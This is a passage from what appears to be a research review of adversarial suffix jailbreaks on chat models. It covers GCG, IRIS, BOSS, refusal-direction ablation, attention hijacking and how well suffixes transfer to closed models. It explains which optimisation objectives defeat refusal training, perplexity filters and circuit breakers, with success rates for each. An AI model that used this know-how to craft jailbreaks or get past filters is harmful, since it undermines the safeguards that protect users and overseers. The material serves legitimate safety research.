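The affirmative opening "Sure, here's" accounts for much of the attacks' success by itself. On average, adding the GCG suffix gave no improvement, and adding the better of the two new suffixes gave only seven points. In the headline range of 38% to 96%, which also includes HarmBench, a request counts as a success if any of the eight suffixes works.

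Li and Liu also gave the other methods eight tries, since extra tries help them too. Random strings with an affirmative opening reached 54% and GCG suffixes 65%. The new suffixes did better because they failed on different requests. Their successes had an average correlation of 0.22, against 0.40 for GCG and 0.54 for random strings. The correlation was lower partly because the eight new suffixes came from two search methods and several selection rules, while the GCG suffixes differed only in their random starting points. The new suffixes had their largest advantage on Qwen2.5-72B, where they reached 38% and GCG reached 5%. GCG did better on two Gemma models.

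The judge agreed well with the authors' labels on 300 responses, but Li and Liu estimate that a stricter judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, would lower the 77% to 58%. The ranking of the three methods would stay the same.

The search for all eight suffixes took about two minutes on one A100 data-centre chip. It used about 1/125 as much compute as one original GCG search, and about 1/17 as much as the more efficient GCG runs in the eight-try comparison.

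Of the four kinds of added text, the ones that closed more of the gap also succeeded more often. This is weak evidence for the new suffixes because Li and Liu selected them to close the gap, but the pattern also held for random strings and a plain "Sure". The new suffixes also moved the model's internal state 2.5 times as far from the refusal direction as random ones did.

The new suffixes consist mostly of plausible text, which makes them hard to filter by perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a text has a perplexity of 23 if predicting each token is, on average, as hard as choosing among 23 equally likely tokens. The median was 23 for the new suffixes and 29,885 for GCG's. Li and Liu applied a published defence that rejects any input with a perplexity above 1,000. With eight tries, GCG's success rate fell from 64.7% to 1.0%, while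 the new suffixes' rate fell only from 76.9% to 76.0%. The filter scored the request and suffix together, and Li and Liu didn't test whether scoring the suffix alone would catch more. A classifier that checked the responses instead cut the new suffixes' success rate to 17.5%.

The suffixes also worked on some models outside the three families. On Mistral-7B, six suffixes together reached 93%, while the opening "Sure, here's" alone reached 52%. On GPT-OSS-20B, the best suffix reached 50%, and the opening alone reached 42%. On Claude Haiku 4.5, a closed model, the suffixes reached 5.4%, which is not clearly different from the opening's 4.0%.

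Li and Liu also trained two Qwen models to refuse requests with four of the suffixes and tested them on the other four. On the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the success rate of the unseen suffixes fell only from 83% to 64%, and a new search found suffixes that worked on 56% of requests. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 30.5% to 1.5%, and a new search found none that worked. They tried only one training set-up and one search budget.

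### Making the decision an explicit token

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, train a model to show whether it will refuse in its first token. During fine-tuning, they put a special "refuse" token before every refusal and a "respond" token before every other response, so the model learns to predict one of the two before it writes anything else. The operator chooses a threshold, and the software inserts the refuse token if its probability exceeds that threshold. In one example, a user asks when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man". The model points out that H. G. Wells wrote it when the threshold is low, but gives a date when the threshold is high.

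Refusal tokens replace a long list of refusal words with one probability that the operator can adjust without retraining. Jain and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B on about 10,000 refusals of several kinds, including refusals to answer questions that lacked necessary information. They tested it on 1,000 requests that it should refuse and 379 similar ones that it should answer. Even without a threshold on the probability, adding the tokens cut wrong refusals from 18.2% to 13.3% and increased correct refusals in every category.

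They also tried a separate token for each of five reasons to refuse. Lowering the threshold for two of them raised correct refusals in those categories from about 85% to 90% and 94%, while wrong refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. With a single refuse token, the same threshold gave 22.8% wrong refusals.

The probabilities are not perfectly calibrated. The model's predicted refusal rate differed from its actual rate by 27 percentage points on average, or 23 after a simple rescaling. The token also doesn't fully determine the response. The model still answered in 29 of 1,048 cases after the refuse token, often with a disclaimer first, and it refused in 46 of 323 cases after the respond token.

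Like the end-of-sequence token, the respond token is an easy target for a loss function. Jain and colleagues note that a user who could type it at the end of a prompt could skip the decision, so interfaces should block users from typing it. They expect that attackers could optimise a suffix against the tokens, but they didn't test this. The 46 refusals suggest that raising the respond token's probability would not always prevent a refusal.

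*ShallowDefend* (2026) moves the explicit decision later by having the model write an assessment of the conversation before a decision token. The divergence between the versions of the model with and without safety training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision token and then fades. An attacker can no longer get past the decision by changing the first word, but the decision token is still a fixed target.

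### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write hundreds or thousands of tokens before answering, but Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that the decision to refuse or comply seldom changes during this reasoning. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal state at the first reasoning token whether its final answer would be a refusal. On four open-weight models, the classifier gave a random refusal a higher score than a random compliant response 84% to 95% of the time. A classifier given only the text of that token did little better than chance. The signal appeared sharply near the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

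Ri and colleagues also cut the reasoning off after 20% of its length and sampled eight answers from that point. They measured disagreement among the eight as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals. This is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. The average was below 0.2, which corresponds to a split of about 95 to 5. The majority outcome was the same with reasoning on or off for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where the outcome changed, each model improved on either harmful or harmless requests but not both.

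Being able to predict the outcome early doesn't prove that the model decided early, because many requests are so clear that any amount of reasoning would lead to the same answer. Ri and colleagues acknowledge this, but their other results are harder to explain this way. When the reasoning seemed to switch between refusing and complying, about 74% of the switches came after the outcome was already nearly certain.

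In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing the first token affects the outcome in models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek R1. These models began most responses with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they went on to refuse. Forcing the reasoning to start with a single safety-related token, such as "Safety", cut the rate of harmful answers from 49% to 20% on one model and from 37% to 4% on another. A full sentence about safety worked no better. Yang and colleagues also trained an artificial token embedding for the first position of the reasoning, which lowered the rates to 5% and 2%. A token trained in the same way but placed at the start of the prompt raised the rates above their original levels, to 65% and 42%.

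*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in models of the same kind, the internal refusal signal dropped sharply at the end of the reasoning, over the last few tokens before the answer. Removing the reasoning made the drop smaller and refusals more common, so the reasoning did affect the outcome. Two reasoning models with stronger safety training, Phi and Qwen3, showed little or no late drop. Yang and colleagues found their drop at the first generated token, but they measured the signal differently, using directions taken from related chat models.

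How much the first few tokens decide may depend on the training. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains a model to reason about safety. The trained model's KL divergence from the base model stays high throughout the reasoning and the answer on safety questions, but low on general ones. Qi and colleagues point out, however, that KL divergence measures only how much the probabilities changed, not whether the change made the model safer.

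If a model starts its reasoning with "Okay" whether or not it will refuse, the logit gap at that first token reveals little about whether it will refuse, and a loss on that token helps an attacker little. Li and Liu avoided this problem with GPT-OSS-20B by starting it directly in its final answer, so their result doesn't show how well the suffixes would work after the model had reasoned.

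## What changes inside the model when refusal fails?

A model computes the logits of its first refusal token from its internal activations. Researchers can measure these activations, edit them and see how the response changes. They have used such experiments to find a signal that largely controls refusal in many chat models, and have begun to trace how adversarial suffixes weaken it.

### The refusal direction

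At each token position, a language model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, and every layer adds to it. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a component called the MLP processes each position separately.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared the residual stream on harmful and harmless requests in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged it over 128 requests of each kind, at every layer and at every template token between the request and the response. Each combination of layer and position gives a candidate vector:

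r = average on harmful requests − average on harmless requests

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, with averages of (5, 2) on harmful requests and (1, 2) on harmless ones. Then r, the difference between the averages, is (4, 0), and only the first number distinguishes the two groups. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidate vectors on further requests and kept the one that best controlled refusal while changing little else. The model's refusal direction, written r̂, is this vector scaled to length one.

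They tested it in two ways. The first, directional ablation, removes the direction from the residual stream at every layer and position:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

The dot product r̂ · x measures how much of the direction is present. In the two-number example, ablation turns (5, 2) into (0, 2). Before ablation, the models refused nearly all of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, but with the direction removed they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. The second test added r to the residual stream at one layer during harmless requests, which made the models refuse those too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

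The first test shows that refusal depends on something along this direction, and the second shows that adding more of it is enough to cause a refusal. Neither test shows that the model has only one such direction, or what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could represent "harm" or "danger".

Removing any direction might disturb a model, so a test like this needs a control. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) translated the refusal direction of Mamba, which has a different architecture, into Mistral's activations. Removing the translated direction from Mistral gave an attack success rate of 60%, but removing a random direction gave 27%, so only the difference between the two rates is evidence about refusal.

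Arditi and colleagues tested for general damage in another way, by building the ablation permanently into the weights and running standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Most models' scores barely changed, except on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where they fell consistently. Anyone who has a model's weights can use the same edit as a jailbreak. On HarmBench, the edited Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 79% of requests, about the same as GCG achieved with a separate search for each request. The edited Llama-2 7B did so for only 23% with its standard system prompt, but for 80% without it.

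### From activations to logits

At the last position, the model multiplies the final residual stream x by a fixed vector uᵢ for each vocabulary token i. Ignoring a rescaling step, the token's logit is

zᵢ = uᵢ · x

Removing r̂ from x therefore changes the difference between the logits of "I" and "Sure" by

−(r̂ · x) × (r̂ · (u_I − u_Sure))

Suppose x is (3, 1), r̂ is (1, 0), and the token vectors are (2, 1) for "I" and (0, 3) for "Sure". The logits are 7 and 3, so "I" is about 55 times as likely as "Sure". Removing the component of x along r̂ leaves (0, 1). The logits become 1 and 3, so "Sure" is now about 7 times as likely as "I".

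This is only the direct effect. When an experimenter edits an earlier layer, every later layer receives a different input and may compute something different. A direction can therefore control refusal even if it barely overlaps with the token vectors, and only measuring the output can show whether it does. The arithmetic also doesn't show what the model writes after the first token.

### One suffix on a small model

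Arditi and colleagues used the refusal direction to study a single adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B Chat. They gave the model 128 harmful requests alone, with the suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. At the last token before the response, the residual stream aligned strongly with the refusal direction for the plain requests and those with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, the alignment was close to its level for harmless requests.

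They then examined the eight attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction. An attention head is a part of a layer that assigns weights to earlier tokens and copies information from them in proportion to those weights. These heads normally attend to the harmful request. When the adversarial suffix was added, the heads attended to it instead and contributed much less to the refusal direction.

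The random suffixes show that not just any extra text has this effect. But the measurements show only that attention, the refusal signal and the response changed together. To show that the shift in attention caused the jailbreak, one would have to change the attention and see whether the response changes. Arditi and colleagues also caution that one suffix on one model is limited evidence.

### How suffixes crowd out the request

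Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) ran such interventions on a much larger sample in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They made 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma-2-2B, each optimised on a single harmful request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

Researchers took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from the suffix to one later group of tokens at a time. Blocking attention to the template tokens just before the response made nearly every attack fail, while blocking it to other groups did so only occasionally. When they repeated the test with an affirmative opening such as "Sure" already in place, the block still stopped more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes, so the suffix does more than produce the opening.

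They also ran the reverse experiment on 300 pairs of a failed and a successful attack on the same request, copying the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. This turned most of the failures into successes, even though the prompt still contained the ineffective suffix. The path through the template tokens is therefore almost always necessary for these attacks and usually sufficient.

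To measure how strongly a suffix uses this path, Ben-Tov and colleagues split the attention output Y at the last template token into contributions from the earlier tokens. If Y_S is the suffix's contribution, its dominance is

(Y_S · Y) / (Y · Y)

The dominance values for all tokens add up to one. If Y is (4, 0) and the suffix contributes (3, 1), the suffix's dominance is 12/16, or 0.75. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other added text, including handwritten jailbreaks. The request's own contribution shrank sharply. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking.

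Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to have higher dominance. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation at layer 20 was 0.55, among the highest of any layer. The pattern held even among attacks that the model refused, so it isn't just a by-product of compliance. This correlation still leaves most of the variation between suffixes unexplained.

Ben-Tov and colleagues then strengthened the effect by rewarding attention from the suffix to the template tokens during the GCG search. They weakened it by finding the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's message to the template tokens and cutting each to a tenth. They tested the second change on 1,500 attack prompts, about 60% of which worked on the unmodified model.

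| Model | Requests an average GCG suffix works on | With the attention reward | Attack success before weakening | After weakening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11% | 21% | 60% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 39% | 60% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 9% | 60% | 24% |

Weakening the effect lowered scores on tests of knowledge and helpfulness by at most 2.2 percentage points. It did not require knowing where the suffix was, so an operator could apply it to any message. But these suffixes came from searches against the unmodified models, and an adaptive attack might find others that spread their influence over more tokens.

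Dominance measures how much a suffix contributes, but not whether the contribution points towards or away from refusal. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* links suffixes to refusal through attention sinks, which are tokens that attract unusually strong attention from later ones. Suffix tokens tend to become sinks, and each sink shifts the residual stream along the refusal direction. Over many layers, these shifts add up and suppress the refusal signal. Amplifying the sinks' influence raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it cut success by up to 84%.

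### Separate features for harm and refusal

The refusal direction may combine the recognition that a request is harmful with the decision to refuse it. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to try to separate the two in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction, and its strength varies with the input.

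Yeo and colleagues shortlisted the features closest to the refusal direction in each layer, then kept the 20 with the largest estimated effect on whether the response starts with "I" or with the first word of a compliant answer. They did this for each of seven categories of harm. They called the features that appeared in every category refusal features (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama) and the rest harm features. Reversing the refusal features produced more jailbreaks than reversing the harm features, even harm features from the same category as the request.

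They then reversed the harm features and measured the refusal features at the template tokens, along with the probability of "I". As a control, they did the same with random feature sets a hundred times as large.

| Model | Fall in refusal features | Fall with random features | Fall in probability of "I" | Fall with random features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 48% | 5% | 0.71 | 0.06 |
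| Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 19% | 0.37 | 0.04 |

This is good evidence that the harm features help drive the refusal features, and it traces the effect to an output probability. The features' names are less certain because they depend on how many categories a feature appears in, and a feature that appears in all of them might represent harm in general.

Successful jailbreaks weakened the refusal features more than the harm features. Yeo and colleagues compared harmful requests reworded to look harmless with plain versions of the same requests. The refusal features were 73% weaker on Gemma and 40% weaker on Llama when the rewording worked, but only 18% and 10% weaker when it failed. In successful jailbreaks, the harm features were 49% weaker on Gemma but only 10% weaker on Llama, which apparently still represented the requests as harmful.

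GCG didn't work on Gemma or Llama in Yeo and colleagues' experiments, although Ben-Tov and colleagues had some success with it on both. Yeo and colleagues instead used suffixes with readable words such as "fictional", which weakened the refusal features by 72% on Gemma and 35% on Llama. Unreadable suffixes may work differently.

Researchers disagree about whether a jailbroken model still represents a request as harmful. *Minionese* (2026) describes experiments in which it did, with harmfulness represented along one direction at the request tokens and refusal along another at the tokens after them. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) reports that effective jailbreaks noticeably weaken the representation of harmfulness. The results may differ partly because of where the researchers measured. A standard chat model reads from left to right, so a suffix can't change the activations at the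 request tokens before it. It can only change activations from the suffix onwards, and therefore how much information about the request reaches the last template token.

### Optimising against the refusal signal

An attacker can also put the refusal signal directly into the loss. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) did this in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, after a surprising result with ordinary GCG. They had made one suffix for each of 50 harmful requests and tried every suffix on all 50. On Llama-2, suffixes succeeded on 34% of the requests they were made for, but the best single suffix succeeded on 88% of all 50. On Llama-3 the figures were 2% and 18%. Choosing the best suffix by its score on the same 50 requests biases that score upward, and GCG results vary a lot between runs. Still, Huang and colleagues suspected that the best suffixes switch off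 refusal in general instead of forcing one particular opening to the response.

Their objective, IRIS, minimises

−(1 − β) · log p(t | x) + β · Σ (r̂ · h)²

The sum covers the residual stream activations h at the last input token in every layer, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The square penalises both negative and positive values, so the search drives the refusal signal towards zero, as ablation does. The target t is the model's own answer after its refusal direction has been ablated.

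With a separate suffix for each request, IRIS combined with GCG succeeded on 58% of requests to Llama-3, compared with 2% for GCG alone. It still reached about 50% with the usual "Sure, here is" target, so most of the gain seems to come from the refusal term.

Huang and colleagues then chose the suffix optimised on Llama-3 that worked best on 50 requests, and tested it on other models with 50 new requests. They also combined IRIS with AutoDAN-Liu, a genetic algorithm that starts from a handwritten jailbreak. Two of the target models use the circuit-breaker defence.

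| Target model | GCG | IRIS with GCG | AutoDAN-Liu | IRIS with AutoDAN-Liu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20% | 86% | 72% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 30% | 14% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 2% | 22% | 56% | 76% |
| o3-mini | – | – | 28% | 66% |
| Llama-3 with circuit breakers | – | 74% | 34% | 46% |
| Mistral with circuit breakers | – | 90% | 70% | 56% |

The refusal term helped in every comparison except AutoDAN-Liu on Mistral. The handwritten starting point also contributed much to the best-known results, 76% on GPT-4o and 66% on o3-mini, since AutoDAN-Liu alone reached 56% and 28%. Among the other reasoning models, the same attack reached 54% on o1-mini, 48% on o1-preview and 90% on DeepSeek's reasoner, though all the OpenAI models in the table are now old.

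On HarmBench, a single IRIS suffix found by searching on Llama-3 without circuit breakers succeeded on 25% of requests against Llama-3 with them. The rate rose to 65% when Huang and colleagues tried all 50 of their suffixes on each request. White-box GCG had succeeded on 2.5%, a figure they copied from the paper that introduced circuit breakers. They used the version of IRIS with AutoDAN-Liu, so the tenfold difference between GCG and the single suffix reflects AutoDAN-Liu's handwritten starting text as well as the refusal term.

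IRIS complements the ablation experiments by showing that searching for real text that lowers the refusal signal also produces jailbreaks. Ablation, by contrast, can put a model into internal states that no text would produce. IRIS is weaker causal evidence than ablation, because a suffix changes many other activations too, and half of the IRIS objective rewards a compliant answer.

### One site or every layer?

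In July 2026, Cakar and colleagues dropped the target response altogether and optimised suffixes only to change the refusal signal. They tried five losses on Llama-2-7B-Chat:

- "Single" squares the signal at one layer and one token position.
- "Negative" uses the signal at the same site without squaring it, so the search can push it below zero.
- "Layer" averages the squared signal over all positions at one layer.
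- "Token" averages it over all layers at one position.
- "All" averages it over all layers and positions.

They ran 200 steps with each loss to find one suffix for many requests, and scored the responses to new requests with three judges.

| Method | Phrase matching | Llama Guard | HarmBench classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No suffix | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Token | 76% | 0% | 0% |
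| Layer | 81% | 3% | 1% |
| Negative | 81% | 3% | 3% |
| Single | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| All | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Ablation of the direction | 98% | 54% | 62% |

Cakar and colleagues take the lead of "All" over "Single" as a sign that the model spreads refusal across layers and positions, but the evidence is thin. The other two judges found no harmful responses when no suffix was used, yet phrase matching counted 39% of those responses as successes. The HarmBench classifier ranked "All" below "Single". "Layer" and "Token" also cover more activations than "Single" but did worse under every judge. Cakar and colleagues also mention that the lead may simply reflect the extra gradient information that a broader loss gives the search.

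After ablation, the model gave harmful answers to 62% of requests, according to the HarmBench classifier, while no suffix raised that rate above 4%. Changing the refusal signal through text is evidently much harder than editing it directly, at least in 200 steps.

The same study introduced Soft-GCG, a search that uses ordinary losses on target tokens. It works like GBDA but lowers the temperature as it runs, for example from 2.0 to 0.1, so that each mixture is close to a single token before the final conversion to text. Soft-GCG had a higher success rate than GCG and took about 2.5 minutes per run, compared with 81 minutes for GCG on the same hardware.

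That success rate again comes from phrase matching, so the speed-up is better established than the quality of the jailbreaks. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, Soft-GCG scored 58% on the 1-billion-parameter model, 34% on the 4-billion and 0% on the 12-billion. It scored 100% on the smallest model, but that model's responses had become incoherent.

### One direction or several?

If refusal depends on several steps in a row, disrupting any one of them can prevent it. So even if ablating one direction prevents refusal, ablating another might work equally well.

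In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to find refusal directions while keeping the model's weights fixed. Their loss is low if the model answers harmful requests when they remove the direction, refuses harmless ones when they add it, and otherwise responds to harmless requests as before. The resulting directions controlled refusal about as well as directions computed from average activations, or better, and removing them lowered TruthfulQA scores by 40% less on average than removing the average-based directions.

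They then looked for several perpendicular directions b₁, b₂ and so on, such that every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + …, with no negative weights,

also controls refusal. Such a set of combinations is called a cone, and they found cones of up to five dimensions. Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because removing b₁ in an early layer changes what later layers compute and so may change how much of b₂ is present. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also required that removing one direction leave the others unaffected, and still found several that worked. A direction found by optimisation may, however, exploit a route that the model rarely uses in ordinary refusals.

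*Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) reports that removing certain attention heads has little effect on a model's safety, but misdirecting their attention undermines it. Someone who only removed the heads would have wrongly concluded that they don't matter.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. These included refusals of unsafe requests, questions with missing information, and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

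Adding almost any of these directions made the models refuse most requests, including harmless ones. The wording of the refusals varied. For instance, directions from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion. But refusal rates were so close to 100% that the test could hardly have revealed differences in how often each direction causes refusal.

Removing the directions was more informative. The table shows the share of previously refused requests that a model no longer refused after a direction was removed. Some directions were computed from a single kind of refusal, and one was computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds.

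| Model | Directions from one kind | Direction from all kinds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0–14% | 81% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14–39% | 70% |
| Qwen-7B | 1–74% | 87% |

The low figures for single kinds of refusal are hard to reconcile with another result from Joad and colleagues. When they removed a direction for safety refusals, refusals of unsafe requests collapsed, while 30% to 50% of some other kinds of refusal remained. Yet in the test above, the main safety direction reversed only 1.8% of refusals on Gemma. The researchers describe their interventions as tests of whether a direction is relevant to refusal, not as proof that it causes refusal.

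Features found with a sparse autoencoder may explain the overlap. A small core of features was active across the kinds of refusal, and a larger set of specialised features was active in only one or a few. Directions that combine the same core with different specialised features would point different ways but have similar effects when added. A direction computed from all 11 kinds would capture more of the core, which could be why removing that direction worked so much better.

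## Do optimised inputs work on other prompts and other models?

A suffix is universal if it works on many requests, and it transfers if it works on a model it was not optimised against. Transfer matters most to attackers targeting closed models, because only the developer has the weights needed to compute gradients.

### One suffix for many requests

Zou and colleagues extended GCG to many requests by adding up the losses. For requests x₁ to xₘ and a shared suffix s, the search minimises

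−log p(t₁ | x₁, s) − … − log p(tₘ | xₘ, s)

where each target t repeats its own request. At every step, the method computes a gradient for each request, rescales the gradients to the same length so that no request dominates, and adds them. The sum gives a single shortlist of token swaps. The method then tests candidate suffixes on all the requests and keeps the one with the lowest total loss.

Suppose one request is for a hot drink and another is for a good book, and both have a loss of 2. One swap lowers the first loss to 0.5 but raises the second to 3.8, for a total of 4.3. Another lowers both to 1.6, for a total of 3.2. The search picks the second swap because its total is lower, even though the first is much better for the drink request.

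The search begins with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones, because starting with all the requests at once worked less well.

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a suffix optimised on 25 requests succeeded on 88% of them and on 84% of 100 new ones. Suffixes optimised for a single request each succeeded only 56% of the time on the same model. On Vicuna-7B, the shared suffix succeeded on 100% of the original requests and 98% of the new ones.

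The Llama result seems to depend partly on luck. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the experiment with three suffixes per model. On Llama-2, the best success rates were 85% on the original requests and 60% on new ones, but the averages were 50% and 38%. A paper that reports one suffix, or the best of several, can therefore show a very different success rate from one that reports the average.

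### One suffix for several models

The same sum can include losses from several models if they share a tokenizer, because each number in their gradients then corresponds to the same token. With different tokenizers, the 500th number might correspond to "tea" in one model and "lamp" in the other. Zou and colleagues combined losses from versions of Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of chat models built on Meta's LLaMA. The models need to share a tokenizer only during the search, since anyone can send the finished suffix to any model as text.

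"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" optimised two suffixes on Vicuna-7B and 13B, and a third on those models plus Guanaco-7B and 13B. It then tested the suffixes on five closed models with 388 requests not used in the optimisation.

| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
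| "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of these suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

In the last row, the attacker gets four tries per request. For PaLM-2, each try sampled eight responses, so the 66% allows up to 32 responses per request. The 2.1% for Claude 2 is about eight requests out of 388.

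Optimising suffixes on Guanaco as well as Vicuna raised the success rate a great deal on Claude 1 but not on GPT-4. Joining the suffixes together more than doubled the success rate on GPT-3.5 compared with suffixes optimised on Vicuna alone, but GPT-4 often replied to the longer input with a request for clarification.

A lower loss on the source models didn't always mean better transfer. During the search with four models, success on the closed models rose for roughly the first half of the steps, then declined while the loss kept falling slowly. Zou and colleagues interpret this as the suffix overfitting to peculiarities of the source models.

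Zou and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 was easy to attack because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's responses. In research on images, attacks are known to transfer well between a model and one trained to imitate it. They suggest testing this explanation by making similar imitations of other closed models. They found that suffixes optimised on LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's responses had the highest average success across a group of closed models. But if their explanation is right, those suffixes should work better on Claude in particular, and the average doesn't show whether they did.

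### Why Meade and colleagues found little transfer

Meade and colleagues optimised suffixes on the same combinations of models and tested them on 13 open-weight models. They measured how much a suffix raised the share of harmful responses compared with the request alone. Some suffixes transferred to Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B-Chat. On Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and one version of the chat model Starling, the average increase was zero.

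They then optimised suffixes directly on six models whose safety training had used preferences between responses. These suffixes didn't transfer consistently either, even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2. Three suffixes optimised on the 13B version raised that model's share of harmful responses by only four percentage points on average. A suffix that barely works on its source model is unlikely to work on others, so some of these transfer failures reflect a weak search.

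The type of safety training strongly affected how well a model resisted GCG. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B to imitate the responses of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Without a suffix, the fine-tuned model gave harmful responses to 0.2% of requests across five test sets, compared with 0% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. But GCG broke the fine-tuned model within the first few optimisation steps, while Llama-2-7B-Chat was much slower and harder to attack.

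On models trained only by such fine-tuning, suffixes were often universal across requests even when they didn't transfer to every model. Suffixes optimised on 25 requests also worked on requests about quite different subjects, including hate speech.

Several differences help explain why these findings differ from those of 2023. Meade and colleagues included open models with preference-based safety training, which were the hardest to attack. They also averaged over three suffixes, whereas Zou and colleagues often reported the best suffix or counted an attack as successful if any suffix worked. Meade and colleagues did reproduce the transfer to GPT-3.5, which may be a special case because of its resemblance to Vicuna, but they found little transfer to GPT-4.

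They also used a different judge for their main results, Llama Guard, which missed most harmful responses in Chao and colleagues' comparison. Such misses could make moderate transfer look small, but they are unlikely to turn frequent success into an average increase of exactly zero on three models.

Finally, the closed models may have changed. Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the attack before publication and expected the examples in their paper to stop working. Meade and colleagues don't draw conclusions from closed models, partly because those models may have been patched. Patches can't explain the results on open models, whose weights stay the same.

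*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), which made 100 suffixes for each source request, also found large differences between suffixes. Success depended on the target model, how vulnerable the request was, and how potent the suffix was. For Vicuna and Llama 2, successes clustered around particular requests and suffixes. An attacker who wants suffixes that transfer therefore has good reason to make many, but still needs a way to choose among them.

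### Choosing suffixes by the hardest requests

*Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) argues that average loss is a poor way to choose between suffixes. Suppose one suffix has losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2.9 on four requests, and another has a loss of 0.9 on each. The first has the lower average, 0.8 against 0.9, but it probably fails on the last request. On the hardest half of the requests, the first suffix's average loss is 1.5, while the second's is still 0.9.

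Their method, BOSS, first discards suffixes that bring too few requests below a set loss. It ranks the rest by a weighted combination of the average loss over all requests and the average over the hardest half. It also replaces one search of 500 steps with ten of 30 steps each, then gives the four most promising suffixes 50 more steps each. The total is still 500 steps, and the method picks the final suffix from all 14 results. It doesn't use the target models until it has made this choice.

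Xiao and colleagues optimised suffixes on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 20 HarmBench requests and tested them on 200. For GCG, the average success rate on seven other models rose from 53% to 70%. The success rate rose from 43% to 81% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 45% to 57% on a Gemini 2.5 Flash model. Search time fell from 471 minutes to 195.

The selection rule seems to matter more than the number of searches. When BOSS used the new rule only to decide which suffixes to continue, and picked the final one by average loss, the average success rate was 57%. When it used the new rule only for the final choice, the rate was 67%. The same pattern appeared with two other attacks. The suffixes that worked on the hardest requests also worked better on other models, perhaps because they weaken refusal in general instead of fitting a few target openings. IRIS, Huang and colleagues' attack on the refusal signal,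 fits this explanation, since it transferred much better than GCG. But Xiao and colleagues didn't examine the models' internals, so the explanation is untested for their suffixes.

Their success rates measure the combined effect of the suffix and an instruction in the prompt, which tells the target model to begin with an affirmative opening followed by "Step 1". They don't report how often this instruction works without a suffix. In Li and Liu's tests, an opening alone succeeded on 35% of requests. The comparison between search methods is more informative because every method used the same instruction.

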